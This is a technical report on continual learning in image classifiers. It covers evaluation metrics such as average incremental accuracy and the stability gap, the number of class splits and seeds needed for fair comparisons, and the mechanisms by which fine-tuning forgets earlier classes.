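Average incremental accuracy depends on how many classes the learner has seen at each test. *Data-Free Reservoir Features for Efficient Long-Horizon Cold-Start Continual Learning* (Jučas and Pan, 2026) shows this clearly. Its method, CIRCLE, keeps running class statistics on fixed random features, so dividing the same stream into more tasks does not change what it learns. On CIFAR-100, CIRCLE's final accuracy was 45.3% regardless of the number of tasks, but its average incremental accuracy rose from 55.3% with 10 tasks to 55.9% with 20, 57.0% with 50 and 57.2% with 100.

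Jučas and Pan call the rise a measuring artefact. If a(n) is the accuracy after n classes and the dataset has C classes in total, then

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a\!\left(\frac{tC}{T}\right)$$

With ten tasks, the tests come after 10, 20 and so on up to 100 classes. With a hundred tasks, they come after every class, including the first few, when the problem is very easy. Accuracy after the first class is always 100%, because there is only one possible answer.

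A learner that remembers only its latest task can also have a respectable average accuracy. The survey *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) reports a final accuracy of 9.09% for fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 with ten equal tasks, about what a learner would score if it were 91% accurate on the last ten classes and got everything else wrong. Such a learner would score 91% after the first task, 45% after the second, 30% after the third and so on, for an average of about 26.6%, close to the survey's 26.25% for fine-tuning. When the stream began with 50 classes instead, final accuracy was again 9.09%, but the average was 22.79%.

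The choice between average and final accuracy can also change which method wins. In the 20-task experiments of Jučas and Pan, AdaGauss, which keeps training its feature extractor, had a higher average than CIRCLE (56.1% against 55.9%), but its final accuracy was 4.5 points lower. Final accuracy is the better guide for someone who wants a classifier for all hundred classes. The average is more relevant to someone who will use the classifier throughout the stream, provided that the methods were all tested at the same points.

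### Streams without boundaries

If tasks blend into one another, there is no obvious moment to add a row to the table. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggested testing more often than once per task, even after every training example. The columns can also be classes instead of tasks. Chaudhry and colleagues define forgetting for a task or for a single label, so an experimenter can track each class without assigning it to a task.

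*New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* defines anytime accuracy as the mean accuracy, at a given moment, on the test sets for everything the learner has seen so far. Testing at many moments exposes methods that merely collect images and train on them just before the last test. Such a method can have excellent final accuracy but would be useless to anyone who needed predictions earlier. At every test, the paper also counts any computation a method does before it can make predictions.

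The mean of these accuracies over the stream goes by the name area under the curve. If A(s) is the accuracy after s training images and the experimenter tests K times at intervals of Δ images, then

$$A_{\mathrm{auc}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A(k\Delta)$$

*AIR* (2024) tests at the end of the first batch after every 1,000 new images, with no extra test at the end of the stream. A single pass over CIFAR-100 includes about 50 tests. Because the tests are spaced by number of images, not by task, dividing the same stream into different tasks doesn't change the average, which fixes the problem with CIRCLE's scores.

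The area also reflects how quickly a method learns. On Si-Blurry CIFAR-100, *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* reports an area of 81.1% and a final accuracy of 82.4% for a method with one learned prompt per layer. The area was also lower than the final accuracy in both versions with ten prompts. On streams with sharp boundaries, the area is usually higher than the final accuracy because accuracy tends to fall as classes accumulate. Blurry streams probably differ partly because old classes keep coming back, and partly because an early test may include classes of which the learner has seen only a few images.

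To measure losses without using boundaries, De Lange and colleagues look for the largest drop inside a sliding window of w consecutive tests. For a set of test images E, with $a_E(n)$ the accuracy at test n, windowed forgetting is

$$\mathrm{WF}^w_E = \max_{m<n<m+w}\big(a_E(m)-a_E(n)\big)$$

They average this over all the test sets and use windows of 10 and 100 tests to catch both sudden and slower losses. Windowed plasticity, the matching measure of learning, uses the largest rise instead of the largest drop.

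### The stability gap

De Lange and colleagues tested a replay method after every training update and found that accuracy on old tasks fell sharply as soon as a new task began, then partly recovered before that task ended. They named this temporary drop, which tests at the end of each task had missed, the stability gap.

To quantify it, they take the lowest accuracy that each old task reaches at any time after its own training, and average over the old tasks:

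$$\text{min-ACC} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\ \min_{n>t_j} a_j(n)$$

Here n counts training updates, and $t_j$ is the update at which task j ended. Worst-case accuracy combines this with the accuracy on the newest task:

$$\text{WC-ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\,a_{T,T} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{T}\Big)\,\text{min-ACC}$$

In the three-task example, testing at the end of each task gives a min-ACC of (30 + 55)/2 = 42.5% and a worst-case accuracy of 57.0%, the same as final accuracy. If accuracy had dropped to 5% on task 1 and 10% on task 2 halfway through task 3, min-ACC would be 7.5% and worst-case accuracy 33.7%, but F and final accuracy would not change.

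Real gaps can be even larger. On Split-MiniImagenet, which divides a hundred classes of photographs into 20 tasks, replay's final accuracy was 32.9%. Testing after every update gave a min-ACC of 0.5%, and testing after every thousand updates gave 3.6%. The network had therefore lost nearly all its accuracy on the typical old task at some point after learning it.

De Lange and colleagues attribute the drop to an imbalance in the gradients, which determine how training changes the weights. When a new task starts, the network already fits the stored old images well, so they produce almost no gradient, while the new images produce a large one. The first updates therefore improve performance only on the new task. The stored images produce larger gradients only after these updates have made the network worse at the old classes, and the network then partly relearns what it lost.

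The same reasoning applies to methods without replay. At the first update on a new task, EWC's penalty has no gradient because the weights have not moved, and LwF's has none because the outputs still match those of the old network. De Lange and colleagues found the gap in both methods, but they tested them on task-incremental and domain-incremental versions of handwritten digit recognition, which are easier than the class-incremental problem. Plain fine-tuning also loses old tasks within the first few updates, but it has no mechanism for recovering them.

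*Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues, 2024) compared two classifiers on the same changing features, using CIFAR-100 in ten tasks and 2,000 stored images. Accuracy on an old task fell by an average of 63% of its starting value with an ordinary trained head, but by only 23% with class means recalculated from all the training data seen so far, so most of the gap came from the head rather than the features. Recalculating those means requires old images, so a strict learner whose features keep changing can't use this remedy. The paper also measured accuracy only once per pass through a task's data, so it may have missed the deepest part of the drop.

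*Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) found the stability gap even when the network trained jointly on the old and new data. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the performance of all four algorithms tested dropped sharply after at least one change of task, then recovered partly or fully. For two of them, networks on a straight line between the weights before and after the change still did well on the first task, so a path without the drop existed, but training did not follow it. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reduced the drop by gradually increasing the weight of new examples, but it falls outside this report's setting because its schedule starts at the task boundary and its experiment used replay.

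For a boundary-free learner, the gap makes the timing of the last test important. Benchmarks normally measure final accuracy when the last task is complete, after any recovery has happened. Accuracy could be much lower for a user who needs an answer just after new classes start arriving. Classifying by class means on a frozen network largely avoids this risk because no training disturbs the old classes, although a new class's mean is unreliable for its first few images.

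### The smallest useful set of numbers

A paper on strict class-incremental learning should report at least these results:

- **Final accuracy over all test images,** beside joint training with the same network and training recipe.
- **The accuracy matrix,** in an appendix or a data file. If there is no room for it, F together with the mean of each task's best accuracy will show whether low forgetting came from remembering or from never learning.
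- **Accuracy over the course of the stream,** with the number of images and classes seen at each test. Any average should come with the same information.
- **The lowest accuracy on old classes,** with the interval between tests. This matters most for a method meant to answer at any moment.

For ten tasks, the matrix has only 55 entries, and readers can calculate final accuracy, average incremental accuracy, F and backward transfer from it.

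## How many class splits and seeds does a fair comparison need?

An accuracy matrix describes a single run. Changing how the classes are grouped, or just the initial weights, changes the same method's matrix, and the change can be larger than the gap between two competing methods. A reasonable minimum for a fair comparison is about ten class splits, with every method trained on the same ten. Three runs are common, but they can usually reveal only a large difference, not a gap of one or two percentage points.

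### What changes from run to run

Four things can vary even when the method, the network and the dataset stay the same:

- which classes share a task
- the order in which the tasks arrive
- the network's initial weights
- the order of the images within each task, along with any random augmentation

A class split is a grouping of the classes into tasks and an order for those tasks. Six classes in three tasks of two allow 15 groupings and 6 task orders, which gives 90 class splits. CIFAR-10 in five equal tasks has 113,400, and CIFAR-100 in ten equal tasks has about 10⁹².

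A paper that reports "five seeds" may have varied any or all of these. PyCIL, a software toolbox for class-incremental learning, has a seed setting that, according to its documentation, shuffles the class order. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026), a study of fine-tuned image classifiers, used two designs to separate the effects. In one, the seed controlled the division of images into training and test sets, the initial weights and the augmentation. In the other, the division stayed fixed over ten seeds, so any remaining variation came from training. The same two designs can separate the effect of the class split from that of training.

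### The habit of using seed 1993

*iCaRL* (2016) introduced the usual CIFAR-100 protocol, in which the classes arrive in a fixed random order, and reported means and standard deviations over ten runs with different class orders. Many later papers use only one order for their main results, which they produce by shuffling the classes with the random seed 1993, also the default in PyCIL.

A shared class order lets researchers compare new results with published ones on the same problem. But developers who test every design choice on one order may end up with a method that suits that order better than others.

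*A Model or 603 Exemplars* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used seed 1993 for its main results, then repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment with seeds 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The ranking of the methods did not change. However, that experiment had 50 classes in the first task, the methods stored old images, and the differences between them were fairly large. In the main results for that division, average incremental accuracy ranged from 63.6% for plain replay to 69.1% for MEMO, the paper's own method. The result is therefore weak evidence that rankings are stable for replay-free methods that start without a large first task and differ by one percentage point.

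Some recent papers still use one class order for most of their results. *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) uses seed 1993 in its main text and seeds 1993 to 1997 for one dataset in an appendix. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Anchoring for CLIP-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) calls a fixed class order the standard protocol and also tests five orders on one dataset. In both papers, the new method kept its lead across the five orders. Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, criticise an earlier study for using a single class order of CIFAR-100 to draw conclusions about which classes a network forgets.

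### How much the class split matters

Studies disagree about how much task order matters, partly because they change different things. *A continual learning survey* (2019) presented the same ten tasks from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, from hard to easy and from easy to hard, and the order made little difference. But its tests were task-incremental, so this result may not carry over to class-incremental learning. In *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning* (2022), reordering two tasks in a sequence of three changed average forgetting by 11 points, whereas retraining with a new seed changed it by about half a point.

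How classes are grouped into tasks can also affect forgetting. *Lifelong Learning with Task-Specific Adaptation* (2025) trained LwF, the distillation method, on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks under three class orders: alphabetical, the usual random one, and one that put similar classes in the same task. Forgetting was clearly worst when similar classes shared a task.

Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Lie of the Average*, measured the whole range for a small problem. They took six CIFAR-100 classes, divided them into three tasks and tested all 90 class splits. For HiDe-Prompt, which trains prompts for a pretrained network, they describe a gap of up to 20 points between the easiest and hardest splits. Some methods without pretraining varied even more:

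| Method | Final accuracy over all 90 splits (%) | Range over three random splits (%) | Range over EDGE's easy and hard splits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 12.5 to 39.0 | 26.2 to 27.5 | 12.5 to 28.2 |
| DER | 16.8 to 45.5 | 24.2 to 34.2 | 26.4 to 41.3 |
| MEMO | 21.8 to 56.7 | 36.5 to 51.2 | 35.7 to 56.7 |
| HiDe-Prompt | 72.5 to 91.2 | 79.7 to 90.7 | 73.0 to 90.8 |
| RanPAC | 98.5 to 98.8 | 98.7 to 98.8 | 98.7 to 98.8 |

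The three random splits came from seeds 0, 42 and 1993. EWC's scores varied by about one point across these splits, but the true range was more than 26 points. RanPAC classifies with statistics computed on a pretrained network, and its scores barely depend on class order. The scores apparently come from one training run per split, so the ranges also include some effect of initial weights and batch order.

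### Similar classes and the EDGE protocol

Lai and colleagues link the difficulty of a split to the similarity between neighbouring tasks. For N classes in K tasks, with $C_i$ the classes in task i, they score a split as

$$S = \frac{K}{(K-1)N}\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\ \sum_{c \in C_i}\ \sum_{c' \in C_{i+1}} \mathrm{Sim}(c,c')$$

Most methods they tested were more accurate when this score was high. Their explanation is that a network must change its weights more when the next task is very different, and so loses more of what it learned. For most methods, this loss apparently outweighs the expected benefit of putting similar classes, such as apples and pears, in the same task, where the learner can compare them directly.

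Their protocol, EDGE, uses the score to choose three class splits:

1. A pretrained text encoder, CLIP, converts each class name into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the classes are.
2. For the hard split, a clustering algorithm puts similar classes in the same task, then arranges the tasks so that neighbours are as different as possible.
3. For the easy split, it spreads similar classes over different tasks and places similar tasks next to each other.
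4. The experimenter adds one random split and reports the mean and standard deviation of the three scores.

Only the experimenter uses the class names, so EDGE does not break either ban.

On the full CIFAR-100, EDGE widened the range of scores for TagFex from 62.2–62.7% with three random splits to 60.8–68.8%. But it narrowed the range for FOSTER, which scored 49.2% on the hard split and 51.2% on the easy one, compared with 48.4–51.5% on random splits. The published mean implies that FOSTER scored 48.4% on EDGE's random split, lower than on the split meant to be hard.

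### Does random sampling need 20,000 runs?

Lai and colleagues argue that random sampling is hopeless for estimating even a method's mean accuracy. For a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, they require about this many class splits, where |Ω| is the number of possible splits:

$$L \ge \frac{\ln(2|\Omega|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For 100 classes, a tolerance of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, they get about 20,000. This figure is high partly because they approximate |Ω|, the number of possible class splits, by $(N/e)^N$, which is far too large for tasks of ten classes. With the correct count of about 10⁹², their formula gives about 10,800.

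The larger problem is that |Ω| should not be in the formula at all. It enters the proof through a union bound, which makes a guarantee hold for many quantities at once. Here there is only one quantity to estimate, the mean. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of values between 0 and 1, states that

$$P\big(|\hat{A}_L-\mu| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2L\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\hat{A}_L$ is the mean of L random runs and μ is the true mean. Solving for L gives

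$$L \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} = \frac{\ln 40}{0.02} \approx 184$$

The number of possible splits makes no difference, just as an opinion poll does not need a larger sample in a larger country.

Even 184 is pessimistic, because the inequality allows accuracies anywhere from 0% to 100%. If scores lie within a 20-point range, the same inequality requires only eight runs. Lai and colleagues claim that knowing the extreme splits reduces the requirement to about 50 runs when scores span ten points, but in that case any single run is already within ten points of the mean.

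Random sampling also did better in their experiments than the bound implies. In the tests with 90 splits, five or six random splits estimated the distribution of scores as well as EDGE's three did. The two approaches converged at around 10 to 20 samples.

Small random samples of splits are unlikely to include the extremes. Three random splits have only a 3% chance of including one from the hardest 1%, and reaching a 95% chance takes 299. Lai and colleagues compared EDGE's splits with 600 random ones on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, using L2P, another prompt method. L2P scored 58.5% on EDGE's hard split, and only 6 of the random splits produced a lower score. None produced a higher score than the 72.3% on EDGE's easy split. Someone who needs to know how badly a method might fail can therefore test far fewer splits by using EDGE.

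### Why EDGE's spread is not a standard deviation

A standard deviation describes how far typical runs lie from the mean, but EDGE deliberately picks two unusual ones. If they lie a distance d on either side of the mean and the random split falls in the middle, the formula that Lai and colleagues use gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2 + 0 + d^2}{3}} \approx 0.82\,d$$

The result depends on how extreme the chosen splits are. If they lie 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, EDGE's figure is about twice the true standard deviation.

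The bird experiment allows a rough check of EDGE's formula. Lai and colleagues found that scores approximately followed a bell curve in their smaller tests. If the 600 random scores do too, with 1% of them below 58.5% and none above 72.3%, their standard deviation is at most about 2.6 points. EDGE's formula gives 5.6 points when applied to 58.5%, 72.3% and the score halfway between them. Its estimate of the mean can also be off, because the easy and hard splits may not be equally far from the true mean.

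Three random splits instead tend to underestimate the standard deviation, and part of the underestimate that Lai and colleagues attribute to random sampling comes from their formula. They divide the sum of squared deviations by 3, while the usual sample estimate divides by 2. For three draws from a normal distribution, their version averages only 72% of the true value.

EDGE's easy and hard scores are best reported separately, as a stress test. A confidence interval calculated from them would be meaningless because the splits were not chosen at random.

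### What seeds do when the class order is fixed

Aouaidjia, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchAdaNet*, measured variation across seeds separately from variation across class orders. Their replay-free method combines frozen features from another dataset with layers that keep training, and acts at task boundaries. They ran it with 15 seeds on one class order, then with five class orders on one seed. They split CIFAR-10 into five tasks and CIFAR-100 into twenty.

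| Dataset and network | 15 seeds, one class order: mean ± SD (range) | 5 class orders, one seed: mean ± SD (range) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 65.9 ± 0.7 (64.8 to 67.0) | 67.1 ± 2.6 (62.9 to 69.7) |
| CIFAR-10, transformer | 64.5 ± 0.4 (63.8 to 65.1) | 65.7 ± 2.4 (61.8 to 67.7) |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional | 22.3 ± 4.1 (17.9 to 28.5) | 30.5 ± 1.5 (28.8 to 31.9) |
| CIFAR-100, transformer | 32.0 ± 1.1 (29.3 to 32.9) | 35.4 ± 1.0 (33.9 to 36.6) |

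On CIFAR-10, class order affected the results several times as much as the seed did. On CIFAR-100, the convolutional network's results varied by more than ten points between seeds, so a fair comparison needs to account for both.

In the CIFAR-100 rows, the worst of the five class orders scored higher than the best of the 15 seeds for both networks. Aouaidjia and colleagues do not explain why. The order used for the seed test may have been unusually hard, perhaps combined with a lucky seed in the class-order test, or the two sets of runs may have differed in some other way. The 95% interval for the convolutional network from 15 seeds is 20.0% to 24.5%, while the mean over class orders is 30.5%, so the interval describes one class order and is no guide to the others.

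A simple model explains why extra seeds can't fix this. Let $\sigma_{\text{split}}$ be the standard deviation between class splits and $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ the standard deviation between training runs on the same split. With m splits and r runs on each, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{A}) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{split}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{mr}$$

Adding runs on the same split reduces only the second term. The CIFAR-10 results for the convolutional network suggest that the first term is about 2.6 points and the second about 0.7. With these values, fifteen seeds on one split leave an error of about 2.6 points in the estimated mean over all splits. The same amount of training spent on fifteen splits, with one seed each, reduces the error to about 0.7 points.

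Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found the same limit in non-incremental training. When they varied only the initial weights, up to 100 runs were at best as informative as two runs in which everything varied, including the choice of hyperparameters. They recommend varying as many sources of variation as possible at once, which requires no additional runs.

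### How wide the uncertainty is

For n random runs with mean $\bar{A}$ and standard deviation s, the usual 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar{A} \pm t_{n-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and is larger for small samples, because a few runs give only a rough idea of the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the intervals are:

| Runs | Multiplier | 95% interval |
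|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | ±5.0 points |
| 5 | 2.78 | ±2.5 points |
| 10 | 2.26 | ±1.4 points |
| 20 | 2.09 | ±0.9 points |

Going from three runs to ten makes the confidence interval about 3.5 times narrower. Three runs also give a very imprecise estimate of the standard deviation. If the estimate is 2 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to more than 12.

These intervals normally leave out the error from the random choice of test images, because all the runs share the same ones. At 50% accuracy on 10,000 test images, this error has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, and running more class splits does not reduce it.

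### Comparing methods on the same splits

A hard class split usually lowers the scores of several methods together. Training both methods on the same splits and analysing the differences removes much of this shared variation. Here is an invented example:

| Class split | Method A | Method B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 38.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 42.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 1.5 |
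| 4 | 45.0 | 43.6 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 41.0 | 40.1 | 0.9 |
| Mean | 41.4 | 40.2 | 1.2 |
| Standard deviation | 2.7 | 2.8 | 0.3 |

If the two methods had used different splits, the 95% interval for their difference would be 1.2 ± 4.0 points, so B could easily be better. With pairing it is 1.2 ± 0.4. The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the two methods' scores:

$$s_{\text{diff}}^2 = s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B$$

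Pairing cancels most of the variation when ρ is near 1. It helps very little when ρ is near zero, as when class order strongly affects one method's results but hardly affects the other's.

*MedCL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of continual learning on biomedical text, applied this design to eight task orders, using an exact sign-flip test. If two methods are equally good, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the test counts how many of the possible sign patterns would give an average difference at least as large as the observed one. The methods ADAPTER and TCL beat replay, but L2 did not.

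With $n$ orders, this test has $2^n$ possible patterns, so its smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/2^n$. For five orders that is 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05 even if one method wins every time. For eight it is 0.008 and for ten 0.002. The t interval gives a firmer answer with five splits only because it assumes that the differences follow a bell curve. More orders also leave room to correct for comparing many methods, some of which would otherwise appear to win by chance.

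Bouthillier and colleagues suggest also reporting how often method A beats method B across paired runs. They would call A meaningfully better if it can be expected to win at least 75% of the time. In their simulations, comparing single runs missed about 75% of real improvements of that size, while their test with 50 runs per method missed about 30%.

### Standard deviation or standard error?

Papers often print a result as a mean followed by ± and a second number, which may be a standard deviation, a standard error or the half-width of a 95% interval. The standard deviation describes how much individual runs vary and does not shrink systematically as runs are added. The standard error, $s/\sqrt{n}$, describes the uncertainty in the mean, so it does shrink with more runs. For example, the 15 runs of the convolutional network on CIFAR-100 by Aouaidjia and colleagues could be reported as 22.3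 ± 4.1 (standard deviation), 22.3 ± 1.1 (standard error) or 22.3 ± 2.3 (95% interval).

They label their own figures in the table of seeds and class orders, but their main comparison also copies results from another paper, including 22.7 ± 0.7 for the replay method OnPro, without stating what the ± means. If 0.7 is the standard deviation over 15 runs, OnPro is very stable, but if it is the standard error, the standard deviation is 2.7 points. A reader who confuses the two could mistake a method with more runs for a more stable one.

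### A practical design

For CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a good comparison would look like this:

- **Choose the settings first,** on separate classes or at least separate class splits.
- **Draw ten random class splits and train every method on all ten.** Use new initial weights and a new batch order each time. Publish the splits themselves, since the same seed can produce different orders in different software.
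- **Repeat one or two of the splits with five training seeds.** This measures how much variation comes from training alone. Keep these extra runs out of the main average.
- **Report the paired differences,** with a 95% interval and the number of splits on which each method won. Give every score in an appendix, and label each ± as a standard deviation, standard error or confidence interval.
- **Add EDGE's easy and hard splits as a stress test,** outside the mean and standard deviation. Seed 1993 can appear separately for comparison with older papers.

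Class order does not affect the final result of some methods, such as class means on a frozen network, so new class splits do not change their final accuracy. If the frozen weights are random, the experimenter should vary the weights instead of the splits.

Ten splits are not always enough. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1 point, ten splits give an interval of ±0.7 points, and detecting a half-point gap takes about 20. Three splits are enough to report a ten-point improvement with some confidence, but too few to rank methods that are a point apart.

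## Why does ordinary fine-tuning forget earlier classes?

Fine-tuning on one task after another seems to leave a network that recognises only the classes of the latest task. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of van de Ven and colleagues, final accuracy after fine-tuning on ten tasks was 7.71%. A network that scored 77% on the last task and zero on the other nine would average 7.7%, and 77% is plausible because separate networks, each trained and tested on one task, averaged 76.83%. The results are similar for their handwritten digits, split into five tasks of two digits each. Separate networks averaged 99.57%, a fifth of which is 19.91%, and fine-tuning scored 19.89%. This explanation fits both datasets closely, but it is an inference because the paper gives no accuracies by task.

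In the CIFAR-100 runs, the convolutional layers were frozen and only two fully connected layers and the head kept training, so drift in the convolutional layers cannot have caused the forgetting.

### How the loss pushes down absent classes

The cross-entropy loss for an image of class y can be written in terms of the scores:

$$L = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating with respect to the score of class c gives

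$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = \begin{cases} p_c - 1 & \text{if } c = y \\ p_c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each training step moves the class scores against the gradient of the loss. The correct class's score rises in proportion to $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is its predicted probability, and every other class's score falls in proportion to its own probability. A class with no images in the current data is never the correct answer, and its softmax probability is always above zero, so every step lowers its score on the current images.

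The head carries this effect over to old images. Since $z_c = w_c \cdot \phi(x)$, a step with learning rate η on a new image x′ changes the score of class c on an old image x by

$$\Delta z_c(x) = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c(x')}\;\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$$

if the features stay fixed. In many networks, including the standard ResNets, the features cannot be negative, so the product of the two feature vectors cannot be negative either. The cat score on an old cat picture can then only fall or stay level while the network trains on dogs and trucks.

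This invented example has two old classes, airplane and cat, and two new ones, truck and dog. Each picture's features are a fixed vector of length 1, and the vectors for a cat picture and a dog picture have a dot product of 0.8 because the animals look alike. The cat weights start at 2.5 times the cat picture's vector, and the weights for the other three classes start at zero. The network takes three training steps on the dog picture with a learning rate of 1, far larger than usual.

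| | Dog picture: airplane | Dog picture: cat | Dog picture: truck | Dog picture: dog | Cat picture: cat | Cat picture: dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.50 | 0 |
| Step 1 | −0.10 | 1.29 | −0.10 | 0.90 | 1.93 | 0.72 |
| Step 2 | −0.21 | 0.83 | −0.21 | 1.59 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| Step 3 | −0.30 | 0.57 | −0.30 | 2.04 | 1.36 | 1.63 |

At the start, the network gives the dog picture a 71% chance of being a cat, so the first step lowers the cat score by 0.71. By the third step, the network classifies the cat picture as a dog. The truck score also falls, but truck pictures later in the same task will raise it again, whereas no later cat pictures will raise the cat score. The 1.63 rise in the dog score on the cat picture contributes more to the misclassification than the 1.14 fall in the cat score.

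Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu used this fixed-feature model in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) to study how forgetting depends on the similarity between tasks. If old and new images share no features, the product is zero and the old scores do not change. If the two tasks are identical, further training does no harm. Forgetting should therefore be worst at intermediate similarity, and they found this pattern when they blended the images and labels of two small CIFAR-10 tasks in varying proportions.

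### Three causes and two factors

The example isolates one cause of forgetting, a head biased towards recent classes. Two others can operate alongside it.

The second cause is feature drift. The gradient with respect to the features is $\sum_c p_c w_c - w_y$, so a step on a dog picture moves its features towards the dog weights and away from the cat weights. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) derives a similar result for a head shared across tasks and describes the extra term as suppressing features that help predict old classes. Cat pictures pass through the same feature extractor, so their features move too, and the old cat weights no longer fit them.

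The third cause, which van de Ven and colleagues suspected, is that the network never trains on classes from different tasks together. If cats and dogs appear in different tasks, it may have no feature that separates them, because neither task required one.

A standard decomposition helps to show what each cause damages. If class y belongs to task t, whose classes are $C_t$, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{c \in C_t} e^{z_c}}}_{\text{within-task prediction}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\sum_{c \in C_t} e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}}_{\text{task inference}}$$

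Kim and colleagues based a theory of class-incremental learning on this product in 2022. The first factor, within-task prediction, is the probability of the right class once the task is known, and the second, task inference, is the probability of the right task. In the worked example, within-task prediction for the cat picture falls only from 0.92 to 0.83, but task inference falls from 0.87 to 0.44, so the probability of "cat" falls from 0.80 to 0.37.

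A biased head mainly hurts task inference, because it favours the latest task as a whole. Missing comparisons also hurt task inference, while feature drift can hurt both task inference and within-task classification. The fine-tuning baseline of van de Ven and colleagues scored 61.43% under task-incremental rules, where guessing would give 10%, so much within-task ability can evidently survive fine-tuning. However, the task-incremental and class-incremental scores come from separately trained networks, and the task-incremental network had a separate head for each task, so training on new classes never pushed down the scores of old ones.

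### What a new head can recover

Probing is the usual way to distinguish damage to the head from damage to the features. The experimenter freezes the feature extractor, trains a new linear head on the old task's data and tests it. If the new head is accurate, the features still separate the old classes.

In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) applied this to CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks. Accuracy on the first task was 82.2% after the network had learned it and 20.8% after fine-tuning on the other nine. Training a new head raised it to 64.8%, recovering 44 of the 61 points lost. With a network four times as wide, accuracy after fine-tuning was still only 21.2%, but a new head raised it to 70.5%.

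Those experiments were task-incremental, as the paper acknowledges. Each probe chose among only ten classes, so it measured within-task prediction and could not show whether the features separate cats in one task from dogs in a later one.

A good probe score is also weak evidence that the network has retained what it learned. When Davari and colleagues trained the network in a single pass, it scored 18.6% on the first task just after learning it, but a probe at the end of the stream scored 39.8%. The increase comes from training the probe repeatedly on the old data and from any general features the network learned later, not from memory of the first task.

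*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) repeats an earlier experiment by Hess, Verwimp and colleagues with an added control. It tracked probe accuracy on the fifth task of CIFAR-100 throughout fine-tuning, including before the network had trained on that task. Once training moved on, accuracy quickly fell back to its level from before the fifth task. On this measure, the features lost nearly everything they had gained from that task, and the probe's remaining success came from features the network had before it saw those classes.

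### Where in the network the change happens

Ramasesh and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes, with a separate head for each, and tested three types of network. They compared each layer's output on the same images before and after training on the second task, using a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotation and uniform scaling. Layers near the input changed little, while those near the output changed a lot.

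Two interventions supported the finding. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task barely affected how well the network learned that task. Afterwards, resetting the highest layers to their earlier weights restored much of the accuracy on the first task, whereas resetting the lowest layers restored much less. The reset test shows that changes in the higher layers reduced accuracy. Low similarity scores alone could not show this, because the layers might have reorganised harmlessly.

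The similarity scores still overstate how much information is lost. Davari and colleagues repeated the two-task experiment with probes. In the fifth of six blocks of a ResNet, similarity had dropped to 0.31, but probe accuracy fell only from 80.1% to 79.0%. In the last block, similarity was 0.22 and probe accuracy fell from 85.8% to 80.1%. The network's own accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 63.6%. Most of that drop therefore came from a mismatch between the changed features and the old head, at least after one change of task.

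*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (Trivedi and Melwani, 2026) reports a similar pattern after ten CIFAR-100 tasks. Accuracy on the first task fell to zero, but a new head trained on the frozen network reached 41.5%. Probe accuracy fell from 61.6% to 46.8% in the last block but held steady or rose slightly in the first three. Trivedi and Melwani conclude that the knowledge remained in the network but became inaccessible.

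This is weak evidence for such a strong claim. The paper gives two different figures for the original accuracy on the first task, 54.8% and 63.0%, and has no comparison with an untrained network. A probe on the first block scored 66.7% at the end, higher than either figure, but a new classifier can do well on the general-purpose features in early layers whether or not the network remembers the task.

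### Shallow and deep forgetting

Recent work attributes more of the forgetting to the features than early probing studies did. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, call the loss in the network's own accuracy shallow forgetting and the loss in probe accuracy deep forgetting. In class-incremental tests they train one probe over all classes, so their measure of deep forgetting also covers distinguishing classes from different tasks.

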